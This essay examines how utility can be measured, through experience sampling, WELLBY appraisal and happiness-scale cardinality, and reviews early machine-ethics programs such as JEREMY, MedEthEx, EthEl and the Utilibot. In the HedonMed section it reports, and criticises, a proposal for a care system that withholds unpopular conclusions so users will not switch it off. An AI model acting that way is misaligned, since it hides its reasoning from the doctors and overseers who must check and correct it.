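Nobody can turn a dial all day to record their feelings, so *experience sampling* uses a beeper or phone to prompt people at intervals to report what they are doing and how they feel. Suppose Dora answers six prompts during 16 waking hours with ratings of 2, 4, −1, 3, 5 and −1. Her average is 2, so the estimate for the day is 2 × 16 = 32 point-hours.

Asking people at random moments how they feel avoids most errors of memory, but it can miss short, intense experiences. With six random prompts a day, there is only about a 6% chance that one will arrive during a ten-minute panic attack. Over many days such omissions average out, provided that people are equally likely to answer whatever they are doing. But someone in the middle of an argument, or having a very good time, may ignore the phone.

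The *day reconstruction method*, which Kahneman developed with the economist Alan Krueger and others, is less intrusive. People divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and record how long each lasted, who they were with and how they felt. In an early study, 909 working women in Texas gave high ratings to time with friends and low ones to commuting. The method covers the whole day and includes duration, but each rating is still a memory and can hide changes within the episode. If Dora's two-hour rehearsal was dull except for a splendid last five minutes, she may rate all of it highly.

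Kahneman and Krueger also proposed a measure that needs no unit of pleasure, the share of time during which a person's strongest feeling is negative. If Ed is mainly irritated for 4 of his 16 waking hours, his score is 25%. This avoids the question of whether his 3 means the same as Dora's. But someone who spends those four hours in agony also scores 25%, so a utilitarian could not use the score to decide which of them to help.

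Frijters (2024), in *Happiness fast and slow?*, describes a 2010 study that used day reconstruction. Unemployed people were less happy than employed people in everything they did, but just as happy over the whole day because they did not spend time at work. Suppose an employed person spends eight hours working at a happiness level of 2 and eight hours on other things at 5. An unemployed person who spends all 16 hours at 3.5 has the same total.

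Frijters objects that this does not fit how desperately the unemployed look for jobs, or the mental stress they suffer. The ratings may miss part of that stress, or people may want work for reasons other than pleasure, such as money or status. A hedonist should not assume the measure is wrong just because people's choices conflict with it, since the case for measuring experience began with the fact that people choose badly.

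In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) compared people's memories of everyday life with the reports they had made at the time, using 131,575 reports from 1,889 people, about 70 each. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced people's later judgments of their wellbeing. The size of the effect depended on the wording of the question and on whether the researchers defined a peak as a moment, a day or a week. Better questions might therefore reduce the bias, but researchers would still need momentary reports to check.

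### Looking for pleasure and pain in the brain

A brain measure could in principle provide a continuous record without interrupting anyone. Pain has been easier to study than pleasure because experimenters can safely produce it in controlled amounts. In 2013 the neuroscientist Tor Wager and his colleagues trained a statistical model to predict pain ratings from brain scans of people whose skin they had heated. In a second group, the model correctly classified painful heat 93% of the time and misclassified harmless warmth as painful 7% of the time. A strong opioid painkiller reduced the brain signal the model measured, as expected if that signal tracked pain.

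The same signal missed some changes in pain, however. In a 2015 experiment from Wager's group, volunteers used their imagination to make the heat feel more or less painful. Their ratings changed, but the signal did not. If pain is what a person feels, the signal seems to capture only part of it. The researchers had used people's reports to build the measure, so it is hard to dismiss the volunteers' ratings as misreports.

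Brain implants allow much longer recordings. In 2023 Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues reported on four people with severe chronic pain. Implanted electrodes recorded their brain activity over several months while they rated their pain several times a day. Models trained on each person's data could predict that person's ratings. The predictions could help adjust treatment, but because each model was trained on one person's data, they do not show that one patient's 6 is as painful as another's.

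Pleasure is also hard to distinguish from desire. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food but still show signs of enjoyment when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. Activity in the dopamine system may therefore reflect how much an animal wants something rather than how much it likes it. Sidgwick had similarly argued, against Spencer, that the strength of an impulse is a poor guide to pleasantness.

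### Can an episode be judged by itself?

Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where a "separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant standard. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) asks when anyone could make that judgment and proposes two requirements.

The first is comprehensiveness, meaning that the measurement captures everything relevant about how a moment feels. Colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. Someone questioned at a party might report how much they are enjoying it and leave out their worry about a medical test.

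The second requirement is that the episode be independent of the rest of the person's life. People can enjoy looking forward to a party for weeks and remembering it for years. Kahneman liked to tell the story of a man who said that a screech at the end of a recording had ruined the whole symphony. Kahneman thought it had ruined only the memory, since the man had already enjoyed most of the music. Read replies that remembering is an experience too, and the man's annoyance may last for some time.

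*Back to Bentham?* partly anticipates this objection. Whether Dora enjoys a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. The theory allows for this because it adds up her feelings, not her activities, and her afternoon readings already reflect what she did that morning. But the record then has to continue for as long as an episode has effects. Read cannot think of any episode that would leave the rest of a life unchanged, and concludes that the method may apply only to entire lives, measured with instruments that nobody yet has.

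That conclusion seems too pessimistic for some practical questions. Researchers could randomly assign patients to two procedures and sample both groups' feelings for the following year. The difference between the groups' totals would include dread, relief and bad memories, without anyone having to work out which moments the procedure had affected. This would be expensive, and small effects would be hard to detect among everything else that happens in a year. Marriages and careers would be much harder to study this way.

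Read's example of Vincent van Gogh raises a different objection. Van Gogh may have had a less pleasant life than many unremarkable people, yet he might have preferred his own. A perfect record of his feelings would show that he was mistaken only if pleasure is all that makes a life good.

### Kahneman's change of mind

Kahneman came to doubt that people want to maximise their momentary happiness. In *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him why people don't spend more time with their friends if they enjoy it so much. Kahneman answered that people want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, which leads them to very different choices, and that this was one reason he had left the field. Frijters quotes a 2018 newspaper interview in which Kahneman said that "the story they tell about their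 lives" matters more to people.

Frijters takes this to mean that Kahneman had adopted life satisfaction as the goal, but in 2022 Kahneman said he had not done that either. He had found that his theory of wellbeing didn't match what people wanted for themselves, did not know how to solve the problem, and had moved on to other things.

The psychologist had less reason to give up than this suggests. People's long-term goals depend partly on predictions about what will satisfy them, and his own research had shown that these predictions are unreliable. Not everyone shares those goals, either. When the behavioural scientist Paul Dolan asked a few hundred students in London, about 60% preferred high life satisfaction to day-to-day happiness, and 40% preferred the reverse.

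Putting the story first has its own problems, as Frijters points out. People constantly revise their stories, so a government would have to decide which version counts. It could also improve the stories by misleading people about what had happened to them, without making their days any more pleasant.

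## Can answers on a 0-to-10 happiness scale be added up?

Life satisfaction is much easier to record than a stream of momentary feelings, because a single question is enough. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and they answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) tells officials how to use the answers to compare policies. The unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, a one-point change in life satisfaction for one person for one year.

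The WELLBY is the closest thing in use to a public unit of utility. In this section, utility means satisfaction with one's life as a whole. A hedonist could ask about happiness instead, but adding up the answers would raise the same problems.

### Counting and pricing WELLBYs

Suppose a council can spend £1 million on one of two programmes. One would find year-long jobs for 200 unemployed people. The other would make 150 occasionally lonely people hardly ever lonely for a year. HM Treasury lists estimates of 0.46 points for the effect of unemployment and 0.7 points for this change in loneliness.

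| | People | Points each | WELLBYs | Value at £13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 200 | 0.46 | 92 | £1,196,000 |
| Loneliness | 150 | 0.7 | 105 | £1,365,000 |

The loneliness programme produces more WELLBYs. A full appraisal would also count wages, which the 0.46 figure for jobs leaves out. The 0.7 figure for loneliness may be too high, because it is unclear how much loneliness itself lowers people's satisfaction.

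The price of a WELLBY doesn't affect which programme produces more of them, but it determines whether either programme is worth £1 million. At £10,000 per WELLBY, the jobs programme would be worth only £920,000.

HM Treasury valued one point of life satisfaction for a year at £13,000, the midpoint of two estimates in 2019 prices. The lower estimate starts from the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, which the government already valued at £70,158. People with no health problems report an average life satisfaction of about 8. Officials assumed that a life at 1 is no better than death, so a QALY is worth 7 points and each point is worth £70,158 / 7 = £10,023. They chose 1 as a compromise, because participants in a small survey put the level at about 2, but far more people give scores of 2 or lower than take their own lives. Using 2 would raise the lower estimate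 to about £11,700.

The higher estimate comes from how life satisfaction rises with income. The economist Daniel Fujiwara found that satisfaction, converted to a 0-to-10 scale, rises by 1.96 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of income. At average earnings of £30,673, an extra pound therefore adds 1.96 / 30,673 of a point, which makes a point worth £15,649. Officials rounded the two estimates to £10,000 and £16,000 and took the midpoint, £13,000. This is a reasonable convention, but there is no particular reason to think the true value lies halfway.

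This method puts the same price on each point for everyone, whatever their income. Counting every point equally is closer to what a utilitarian wants than counting every pound equally, as the compensation test does. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update the guidance. She replied that the government had just reaffirmed the importance of wellbeing in its main appraisal manual, but she announced no revision.

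### What the addition assumes

Adding up WELLBYs requires three assumptions:

- *Equal steps.* Going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8.
- *Equal use by different people.* A rise of one point means as much for Ann as for Bob.
- *Stable use over time.* Ann's 6 means the same after a programme as it did before.

If a person always answers 2 points too high, the error cancels out when researchers subtract an earlier score from a later one. But avoiding high and low numbers makes a person's gains look smaller than they are.

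A programme may also change how people use the scale. The forum post *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* describes a hypothetical case in which people answer 5 before a programme and 5.5 afterwards, but now say they were really at 3 before. On their new scale they have gained 2.5 points, not 0.5. They could be mistaken, since someone who has just finished therapy may remember the past as worse than it was.

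### Stretching the scale

Most of the recent debate has been about whether the steps between points on the scale are equal. Suppose two people live in Northtown and both answer 6, while in Southtown one person answers 3 and the other 8. If the steps are equal, Northtown has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if the steps from 6 to 7 and from 7 to 8 are each twice as large as the steps below them, an 8 stands for 10, and the same answers give Southtown the higher average, 6.5 against 6.

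Some rankings hold however the scores are spaced. Northtown would always rank ahead if, for every score below 10, it had a smaller share of people at or below that score than Southtown. Neither town meets this condition, because nobody in Northtown is at or below 3, compared with half of Southtown, but everybody in Northtown is at or below 6, again compared with half of Southtown.

In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that nearly all published findings about happiness are open to this kind of reversal. Their proof concerns the feelings behind the answers, which economists often model as a bell curve. Suppose group A has an average happiness of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and group B has an average of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 2. Now stretch the scale so that each extra point multiplies happiness by *e*, or about 2.7. The average of a bell curve stretched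 in this way is

e^(mean + variance/2)

which is e^6.5, or about 665, for group A and e^7.5, or about 1,808, for group B. Group B overtakes because it has more people at the very top, where the stretching has the largest effect. If the happier group is the more varied one, stretching the bottom of the scale can reverse the ranking instead. When both groups follow bell curves, only an exactly equal spread rules out a reversal.

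The proof is correct, but it does not show that anyone uses the scale this way. On the stretched scale, someone at 10 is about 20 times as happy as someone at 7.

### How people space the numbers

Kaiser and Lepinteur investigated how much stretching is realistic in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026, first released in 2025). They measure unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes by its largest possible value. The resulting index is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. On a 0-to-10 scale, it is 0.11 if each of the top five steps is twice as large as each of the bottom five, and 0.17 if each is three times as large. Reversing the ranking of Northtown and Southtown takes an index of only about 0.05.

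In April 2026, researchers asked 1,127 people in the UK and the US to rate their life satisfaction. Each person then dragged a marker for each number along a line, spacing the markers to show how they had understood the scale. The markers started in random positions so that people who barely moved them would not appear to have chosen equal steps. To check comprehension, the researchers also described an uneven spacing and asked participants to reproduce it.

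Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average index was 0.17 after corrections for low effort and for the about 36% who said they had meant the steps to be equal. Roughly another third had an index below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5. Most other methods gave somewhat lower figures. For example, comparing people's 0-to-10 ratings of their own height with their actual heights gave an index of 0.14.

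Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures from equal steps mild. They are mild compared with Bond and Lang's exponential scale, but an index of 0.17 can still mean that half the steps are three times as large as the other half. The unevenness differs from person to person, so some of it should average out in a large survey. The markers show only how people say they spaced the numbers, so the evidence depends on introspection, as Sidgwick's comparisons of his own pleasures did.

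### Signs survive, sizes do not

Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses in 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals. These contained 28,522 coefficients, each an estimate of how reported wellbeing changes with something such as income or marriage when other factors stay the same. For comparison, they also reran 23,104 coefficients from 16 papers that used similar scales for subjects such as trust, attitudes to risk and political views. For each coefficient, they looked for the least uneven spacing between points on the scale that would change its sign, making something that seemed to raise wellbeing seem to lower it, or the reverse.

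Some spacing of the answers could change the sign of about 60% of the wellbeing coefficients. The share fell to about 25% when the index was no more than 0.2. Most coefficients in the collection were for background variables and did not appear in the original papers. Realistic spacings reversed almost none of the results that the papers discussed and that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Bond and Lang's objection is therefore much less damaging in practice than in theory. It also applies to measures other than happiness. In the top five journals, some spacing could reverse 41% of the wellbeing coefficients, compared with 58% for trust and 56% for risk.

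The relative sizes of effects were much less stable. Nine of the studies covered both unemployment and household income, so the researchers could compare the harm from unemployment with the benefit from a one-unit rise in the logarithm of income. Across realistic spacings, the average ratio ranged from 2 to 5. In a US survey of 1.2 million people, equal steps implied that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. With an index of up to 0.2, the figure could range from $186,000 to $312,000.

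A utilitarian sum needs these relative sizes. From signs alone, the council could learn that both its programmes do some good, but it has to choose between them. The loneliness programme leads by 105 WELLBYs to 92. If the unemployed people start lower on the scale, and the steps there are 20% larger than those the lonely people climb, the jobs programme produces the equivalent of 110 WELLBYs and wins. Signs are enough to identify a policy that helps some people and harms nobody, but economists could already recommend such policies without measuring anyone's happiness.

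The price of a WELLBY is uncertain for the same reason. The £16,000 estimate depends on the size of an income coefficient, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that such coefficients change considerably with the assumed spacing between points on the scale.

### Taking the numbers at face value

The philosopher Michael Plant defends the usual practice in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (2024). He argues that researchers should ask how close the scales are to cardinal, not whether they are perfectly cardinal.

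Plant also gives a reason to expect equal steps. People who answer a survey usually want the researchers to understand them, but they cannot agree on a scale with everyone else beforehand. Their problem is like that of two strangers who have to meet in New York without being able to communicate. When the economist Thomas Schelling put that problem to his students, the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Plant thinks the obvious choice for a happiness scale is to make the steps equal and let 0 and 10 stand for the realistic extremes. Someone who used a logarithmic scale could not expect anyone to guess it.

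This explains why people would try to use equal steps, but it doesn't show that they can. Dora may want her 8 to be as far above her 7 as her 4 is above her 3, but be unable to tell whether it is.

Plant also cites a study in which people rated their net mood twice, a week apart. The ratings changed by about the same amount at every level. If the top steps of the scale covered much larger differences in mood than the others, very happy people's ratings should have changed unusually little. The result is good evidence that the top steps are not vastly larger, provided that happy and unhappy people's moods vary equally. In another study, about 6,000 of 75,000 people said their lives had got better or worse over the past year while their scores indicated the opposite. Even if all these contradictions arose because people had changed how they used the scale, higher income would still be associated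 with higher wellbeing, and unemployment with lower wellbeing.

Plant concludes that few, if any, practical conclusions would change if researchers stopped assuming the scale is cardinal. But the conclusions he considers are mostly about signs and rankings. He acknowledges that it would be better to ask whether a government's priorities would change, and says there has been too little work on those priorities to find out. Kaiser and Lepinteur's later results suggest that some priorities would change, at least where two policies are close.

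### Is there anything to stretch?

Everyone in this dispute assumes that satisfaction comes in amounts. Even someone who suspects that answers rise with the logarithm of happiness assumes this, because only an amount can have a logarithm. Like Michell, Larroulet Philippi separates this assumption from the question of how to measure satisfaction, and notes in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that critics sometimes confuse the two.

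Plant assumes that feelings are quantities because people can be more or less happy. Michell would object that this shows only that feelings can be ranked. The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes von Kries went further and held that nobody can conceive of one pain being exactly ten times as strong as another. He compared the idea to asking what length is equal to a second.

Larroulet Philippi does not think such arguments should make optimists give up. Temperature also began as a ranking of hotter and colder, and scientists took centuries to justify measuring it as a quantity. They did so by connecting it to other quantities and making successful predictions. Happiness researchers have made a small start. Kaiser and Lepinteur mention that people's satisfaction with their jobs and homes predicts whether they will leave them, and that the relationship is close to a straight line. But this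 is far from a theory of satisfaction comparable to the theory of heat, and Larroulet Philippi leaves the burden of proof with the optimists.

### Correcting for differences between people

Even if each person's scale has equal steps, Ann's steps might be larger than Bob's. Researchers can check this by asking people to rate the same imaginary life. Plant describes a European study that did this and used the ratings to adjust each country's average, which moved Denmark from first place to third. The method assumes that everyone sees the imaginary life the same way. When Germans read about John, a widower with heart problems and ten grandchildren, about 30% thought he was satisfied or very satisfied, and 20% thought he was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. They may have disagreed about John's life rather than about what the labels mean.

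Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, use calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. Suppose Ann rates two pictures 2 and 8 for brightness, while Bob rates them 4 and 7. The same difference covers six of Ann's points and three of Bob's, so one of his points equals two of hers. Doubling his scores and subtracting 6 converts them to her scale. A rise in his life satisfaction from 6 to 7 then becomes a rise from 6 to 8.

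Benjamin and colleagues recruited about 3,350 people online and found substantial differences in how they used the scale, some of them related to demographic characteristics. Kaiser (2026), in comments on the paper, notes that correcting for these differences changed the regression coefficients only modestly. The corrected answers predicted measurable things such as height, weight and pollution better than the raw ones, which suggests that the method removes some distortion. But the participants were all in the United States, and nobody yet knows whether the results hold across cultures. According to the Unjournal's page on the paper, this is an interim version, and a revision with new survey data is on the way.

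The correction works only if Bob uses numbers for his life the same way he uses them for pictures. It doesn't fix the problem of unequal steps, because it only shifts and stretches each person's whole scale. Even if the pictures show that Ann and Bob now use numbers alike, an 8 may not feel as good to him as it does to her. Robbins's visitor could accept every corrected score and still insist that his own caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from an 8.

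## What did the first utilitarian machine ethics systems compute?

An official comparing two programmes in WELLBYs multiplies the number of people each would help by the points each person would gain. In the early 2000s, three American academics, the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, wrote a program that does a similar sum for everyday choices. They named it JEREMY, after Bentham. It is the first project listed on the Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, where it is dated 2004. The Andersons also use "machine ethics" as the name for the field they helped to found, which tries to make machines behave ethically towards people.

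Some of the systems that followed ran on computers or small robots, and others were only designed. In this section, utility means pleasure minus pain, except where a designer substituted something easier to observe, such as health or danger.

### JEREMY

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) explains how the program JEREMY works. For each act and each person it affects, the user enters how pleasant or unpleasant the act would be, choosing from five levels, and whether this is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. JEREMY converts the levels into 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It then multiplies each level by its likelihood, adds up the results for each act, and displays the act with the highest total. If two acts tie for the highest total, both are right.

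Suppose Dora can either practise the trumpet tonight or invite Ed round to play cards. She would very likely find the practice very pleasurable, and Ed is somewhat likely to find it somewhat displeasurable. Both would very likely find the card game somewhat pleasurable.

| | Dora | Ed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trumpet practice | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Card game | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1.6 |

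JEREMY recommends the card game. But if the programmers had coded "very pleasurable" as 3 instead of 2, the practice would score 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9, and JEREMY would recommend it instead. Dora's answers, which are the same in both cases, show only that she would enjoy the practice more than the cards, and the amounts come from the programmers' codes.

The codes are also too coarse for rare disasters. A risk of killing a pedestrian counts as −2 × 0.2 = −0.4, whether the chance is one in five or one in a million. Because −2 is the lowest level, being killed counts the same as a very unpleasant evening. A fuller version of the algorithm also multiplies by duration, for example in days, so it would count a bad year as worse than a bad evening.

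Dora had to think of the acts, list the people affected, predict what would happen and judge how much each person would enjoy it. The programmers supplied the scale and assumed it meant the same for everyone. The program did only the remaining arithmetic, which Dora could have done on paper.

Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal version of JEREMY might follow the theory better than people do, because it would calculate strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible act. They add that it would need the same data a person would. The actual program calculates strictly and gives every person the user names the same weight. But a selfish user can still rate their own pleasures too highly, and the program considers only the acts the user enters.

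### Why its authors gave up the theory

The team had required an ethical theory to be consistent, give an answer in every dilemma, be possible to follow, and agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism could meet the first three requirements but failed the fourth, because it allows people to violate someone's rights whenever this produces enough good. Their example was killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

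Suppose survival is very pleasurable, death is very displeasurable, and both are very likely once the user has chosen an act. JEREMY's codes then give each survival a value of 1.6 and each death a value of −1.6. Killing one person to save five scores 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4, while letting the five die scores 1.6 − 5 × 1.6 = −6.4. The Andersons also objected that what people deserve depends on what they have done, whereas the calculation considers only what will happen next.

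A utilitarian can reject the fourth test instead of the theory. Experts in Bentham's day condemned sex between men, and Bentham used his calculation to disagree with them, rightly. But people will be reluctant to rely on a machine whose advice strikes almost everyone as monstrous, so the test makes practical sense even for someone who doubts that intuitions are a guide to the truth.

Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, asks whether the usual objections to utilitarianism apply to robots. The philosopher Bernard Williams made one of these objections, that the theory requires people to set aside the commitments that give their lives meaning. In his example, a man who saves his drowning wife instead of a stranger should not need an impartial justification. Grau thinks this objection has little force against a robot, because its makers can avoid giving it such commitments.

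The second objection is that benefits to others do not make up for harm to one person. This holds whether a human or a robot does the harm, so Grau concludes that robots should not treat people on utilitarian lines. He thinks robots could treat each other that way if they were able to feel but had no individual identity.

Grau's main example comes from the 2004 film *I, Robot*. A robot can try to save either a policeman, with a 45% chance of success, or a young girl, with an 11% chance. It saves the policeman, who never forgives it. If both lives have the same value, the robot calculated correctly. Saving the girl would have been the better choice if her survival was worth more than about 4.1 times as much as his (0.45 / 0.11). Grau accepts that her survival might have been worth that much, since she had longer to live and more people would have missed her. But he thinks the policeman really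 objects to the robot calculating at all.

### From weights to rules

Anderson and colleagues turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties. They should keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid causing harm and improve themselves. Each is a *prima facie* duty, which means a stronger duty can override it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case.

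In the team's next program, W.D., the user estimated how far each act satisfied or violated each duty. The program scored each act by a weighted sum of these estimates and adjusted the weights when its answers conflicted with the user's intuitions. The team then decided that such weights could not express how duties relate to each other.

MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on one medical dilemma, uses learned rules in place of the earlier weights. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and the doctor or nurse must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life and respecting the patient's autonomy.

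The harm that treatment would prevent can be 0, 1 or 2, and so can the improvement it would bring. Trying again scores plus these amounts and accepting scores minus them. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, meaning informed and free of pressures such as pain or irrational fear, and +1 if it is not. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The team trained the program on four:

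| The patient refuses | Harm | Improvement | Fully autonomous? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-held religious beliefs | 2 | 2 | Yes | Accept |
| A drug that would ease some symptoms, because of false rumours | 0 | 1 | No | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he denies having cancer | 1 | 1 | No | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, because he is depressed | 0 | 2 | No | Try again |

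These cases show why a weighted sum fails. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights on harm, improvement and autonomy. In the first case, accepting is 3 points ahead on autonomy and 4 behind on each of the other duties, so 3*a* must be greater than 4*h* + 4*b*. In the third case, trying again is 2 ahead on harm and improvement and 2 behind on autonomy, so 2*h* + 2*b* must be greater than 2*a*. No positive weights satisfy both conditions, because the first requires *a* to be more than four thirds of *h* + *b* and the second requires it to be less than *h* + *b*.

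MedEthEx uses a method called inductive logic programming. The program starts from the hypothesis that any act is preferable to any other, then narrows it until it fits the four right answers and excludes the four wrong ones. It ended up with four conditions, any one of which is enough to make the first of two acts preferable:

1. It is at least 3 points ahead on autonomy.
2. It is no more than 1 point behind on autonomy, 1 behind on harm and 3 behind on improvement.
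3. It is at least 1 point ahead on harm and no more than 2 behind on autonomy.
4. It is at least 3 points ahead on improvement and no more than 2 behind on autonomy.

The doctor should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose a large improvement in quality of life. This principle also gives the answers the team considered correct in the other 14 cases.

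Twelve of the 14 cases follow directly from the training cases, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will lead to death, the doctor should also accept one that will do less harm, which settles eight cases. Four more follow in the same way. Only two require real generalisation. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous and risks harm but forgoes no improvement. The team also took the answers it counted as correct from a book by two philosophers and from its own ethicist, so the program was learning their judgments.

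The weights also fail partly because of how the actions are scored. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 on autonomy instead of 2, weights of 2 on harm, 1 on improvement and 1.5 on autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. A utilitarian could therefore agree with every verdict by holding that overriding an informed patient enormously damages their welfare. But the 10 would then act as a veto, because no scores on the other two scales are large enough to outweigh it.

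In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson grants that net good may be the only thing that matters ethically. He still prefers to list several duties because they make the reasons for a decision easier to see.

### A robot that reminds patients

The Andersons reused the principle in EthEl, a system that reminds elderly patients to take their medicine. EthEl decides whether to remind the patient and, if the patient ignores the reminders, whether to notify a supervisor. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do and how long that harm would take to occur. The doctor also enters the greatest benefit of the medicine and how long that benefit would take to wear off.

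As time passes after a missed dose, EthEl raises the scores for reminding and lowers those for not reminding. It issues a reminder once the principle favours one. A missed dose of insulin would therefore lead to a reminder sooner than a missed vitamin pill. EthEl doesn't ask a user to rate each choice, but it relies on predictions the doctor made in advance.

*Robot Be Good*, the Andersons' article in Scientific American, describes running the principle on Nao, a small humanoid robot that could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient and email the supervisor. The Andersons also imagine a more capable EthEl, which they had not built, that would spend its day fetching drinks, calling nurses and recharging itself when nothing more important needed doing.

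### The case for a utilitarian carer

The ethicists Comstock and Lucas think the Andersons chose the wrong theory. In *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, they argue that people have one overriding duty, to "satisfice expected welfare", and that artificial agents have the same duties as people. To satisfice is to choose an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. This lets the agent take into account the resources it needs to gather information and calculate.

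Comstock and Lucas expect critics to say that nobody can put numbers on moral values. For example, if John arrives fifteen minutes late for George's wedding and offers him $15 as compensation, George would be right to take offence. They reply that patients also resist when doctors ask them to rate their pain from 1 to 10, but usually settle on a number or a range. They add that the Andersons need numbers too. This is a fair point against MedEthEx, which codes a patient's death as a 2, but it does not show that anyone's numbers are correct.

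Comstock and Lucas propose HedonMed, an imaginary successor to EthEl. Like the philosopher R. M. Hare, they distinguish two levels of moral thinking. With enough time and information, HedonMed would calculate which acts produce enough happiness. Otherwise, it would follow rules of thumb that have worked well in the past, then replace the resulting answer with the calculated one once the calculation was finished.

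Suppose a dying patient is considering morphine, and relatives disagree about whether it would spoil the patient's last days. Until someone has established the facts, HedonMed could follow the rule that nobody needs to suffer unnecessary pain.

At first HedonMed would give much the same advice as EthEl. Their advice would differ for patients like the one who refuses antibiotics for religious reasons. MedEthEx's principle never overrides a fully autonomous decision. HedonMed would give weight to autonomy because people are happier when they feel in control, but in rare cases it would override a patient's decision for their own welfare.

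Comstock and Lucas describe EthEl as adding up its three scores. If a reminder scored 0, 0 and −1, for a total of −1, and silence totaled 2, EthEl would stay silent. The Andersons instead describe EthEl as using the learned conditions. The difference matters because, with a simple sum, two large benefits could outweigh a fully autonomous refusal.

Their own proposal is not entirely clear either. They say a choice is good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. That resembles a Pareto improvement. But they also say a doctor should leave Paul in mild pain if Peter will die without the medicine, which requires weighing one patient's welfare against the other's. In their last sentence, they give machines the duty to produce "the greatest good", which is no longer satisficing.

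HedonMed would also withhold any answer so unpopular that its users would switch it off. Comstock and Lucas present this as a way to keep the system in use until people come to accept such answers. But doctors could hardly check a system that withheld its most controversial conclusions.

### The Utilibot's health scale

HedonMed would need to know how happy each patient is. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) avoids this difficulty by starting with health, which sensors can partly observe. Cloos designed but did not build the Utilibot, a household robot that would mop floors, make tea and clean worktops while watching over one person.

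The design has four parts. The first is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, that tracks the user's health. It would contain probabilities such as that of a stroke given high blood pressure, and would update its estimates as readings arrived from a wearable monitor. The second is a network that covers dangers in the home, such as the probability of a fall given a wet floor. The third adds the robot's possible acts and the utility of their outcomes.

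The last part plans ahead by treating the problem as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states the world could be in, the probability T(s, a, s′) that act *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and a reward R(s) for being in each state. In its simplest form, the long-term value of a state is

U(s) = R(s) + maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) × U(s′)

so a state is good if it is good in itself or if it leads to good states. Spraying cleaner on fruit does no immediate harm, for example, but it leads to a state in which somebody may eat the fruit. Cloos would therefore give the robot a negative reward for spraying food.

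Suppose the robot gets a reward of 5 for a clean floor, and a fall has a utility of −500. If it mops now, there is a 2% chance that the user will slip, so the expected value is 5 − 10 = −5. If it waits until the user is in bed, the chance is 0.1% and the expected value is 4.5. Leaving the floor dirty is worth 0, so the robot waits. If the user plans to stay up all night, the robot should not mop unless the designer makes a clean floor worth more than 10. The designer must therefore decide how much a clean floor is worth relative to a fall, even when the robot cares for only one person.

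Cloos puts health on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs. A body temperature of 108 °F would score −1000, and a fever of 104 °F might score −800. He says the scale isn't arbitrary because the ideal values are facts about the human species. But such facts don't determine how bad it is to depart from the ideal.

Since the Utilibot maximises expected utility, a standard gamble can test its utility values. Suppose a drug has an 80% chance of killing the patient and a 20% chance of restoring perfect health. Its expected utility is 0.8 × (−1000) + 0.2 × 1000 = −600, which is higher than the −800 assigned to a fever, so the robot should give the drug to someone who would otherwise stay feverish. Cloos offers the −800 only as an example, but any scale based on distance from normal readings would need this kind of check.

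Cloos left the measurement of pleasure and pain to a planned second version, which would use questionnaires and Kahneman's experienced utility. He left the comparison of different people's welfare to a third, which would consider two people's happiness and add game theory. He answered the objection that nobody could compute all the consequences of an act with the usual reply that utilitarianism is a standard of rightness, not a procedure for making decisions.

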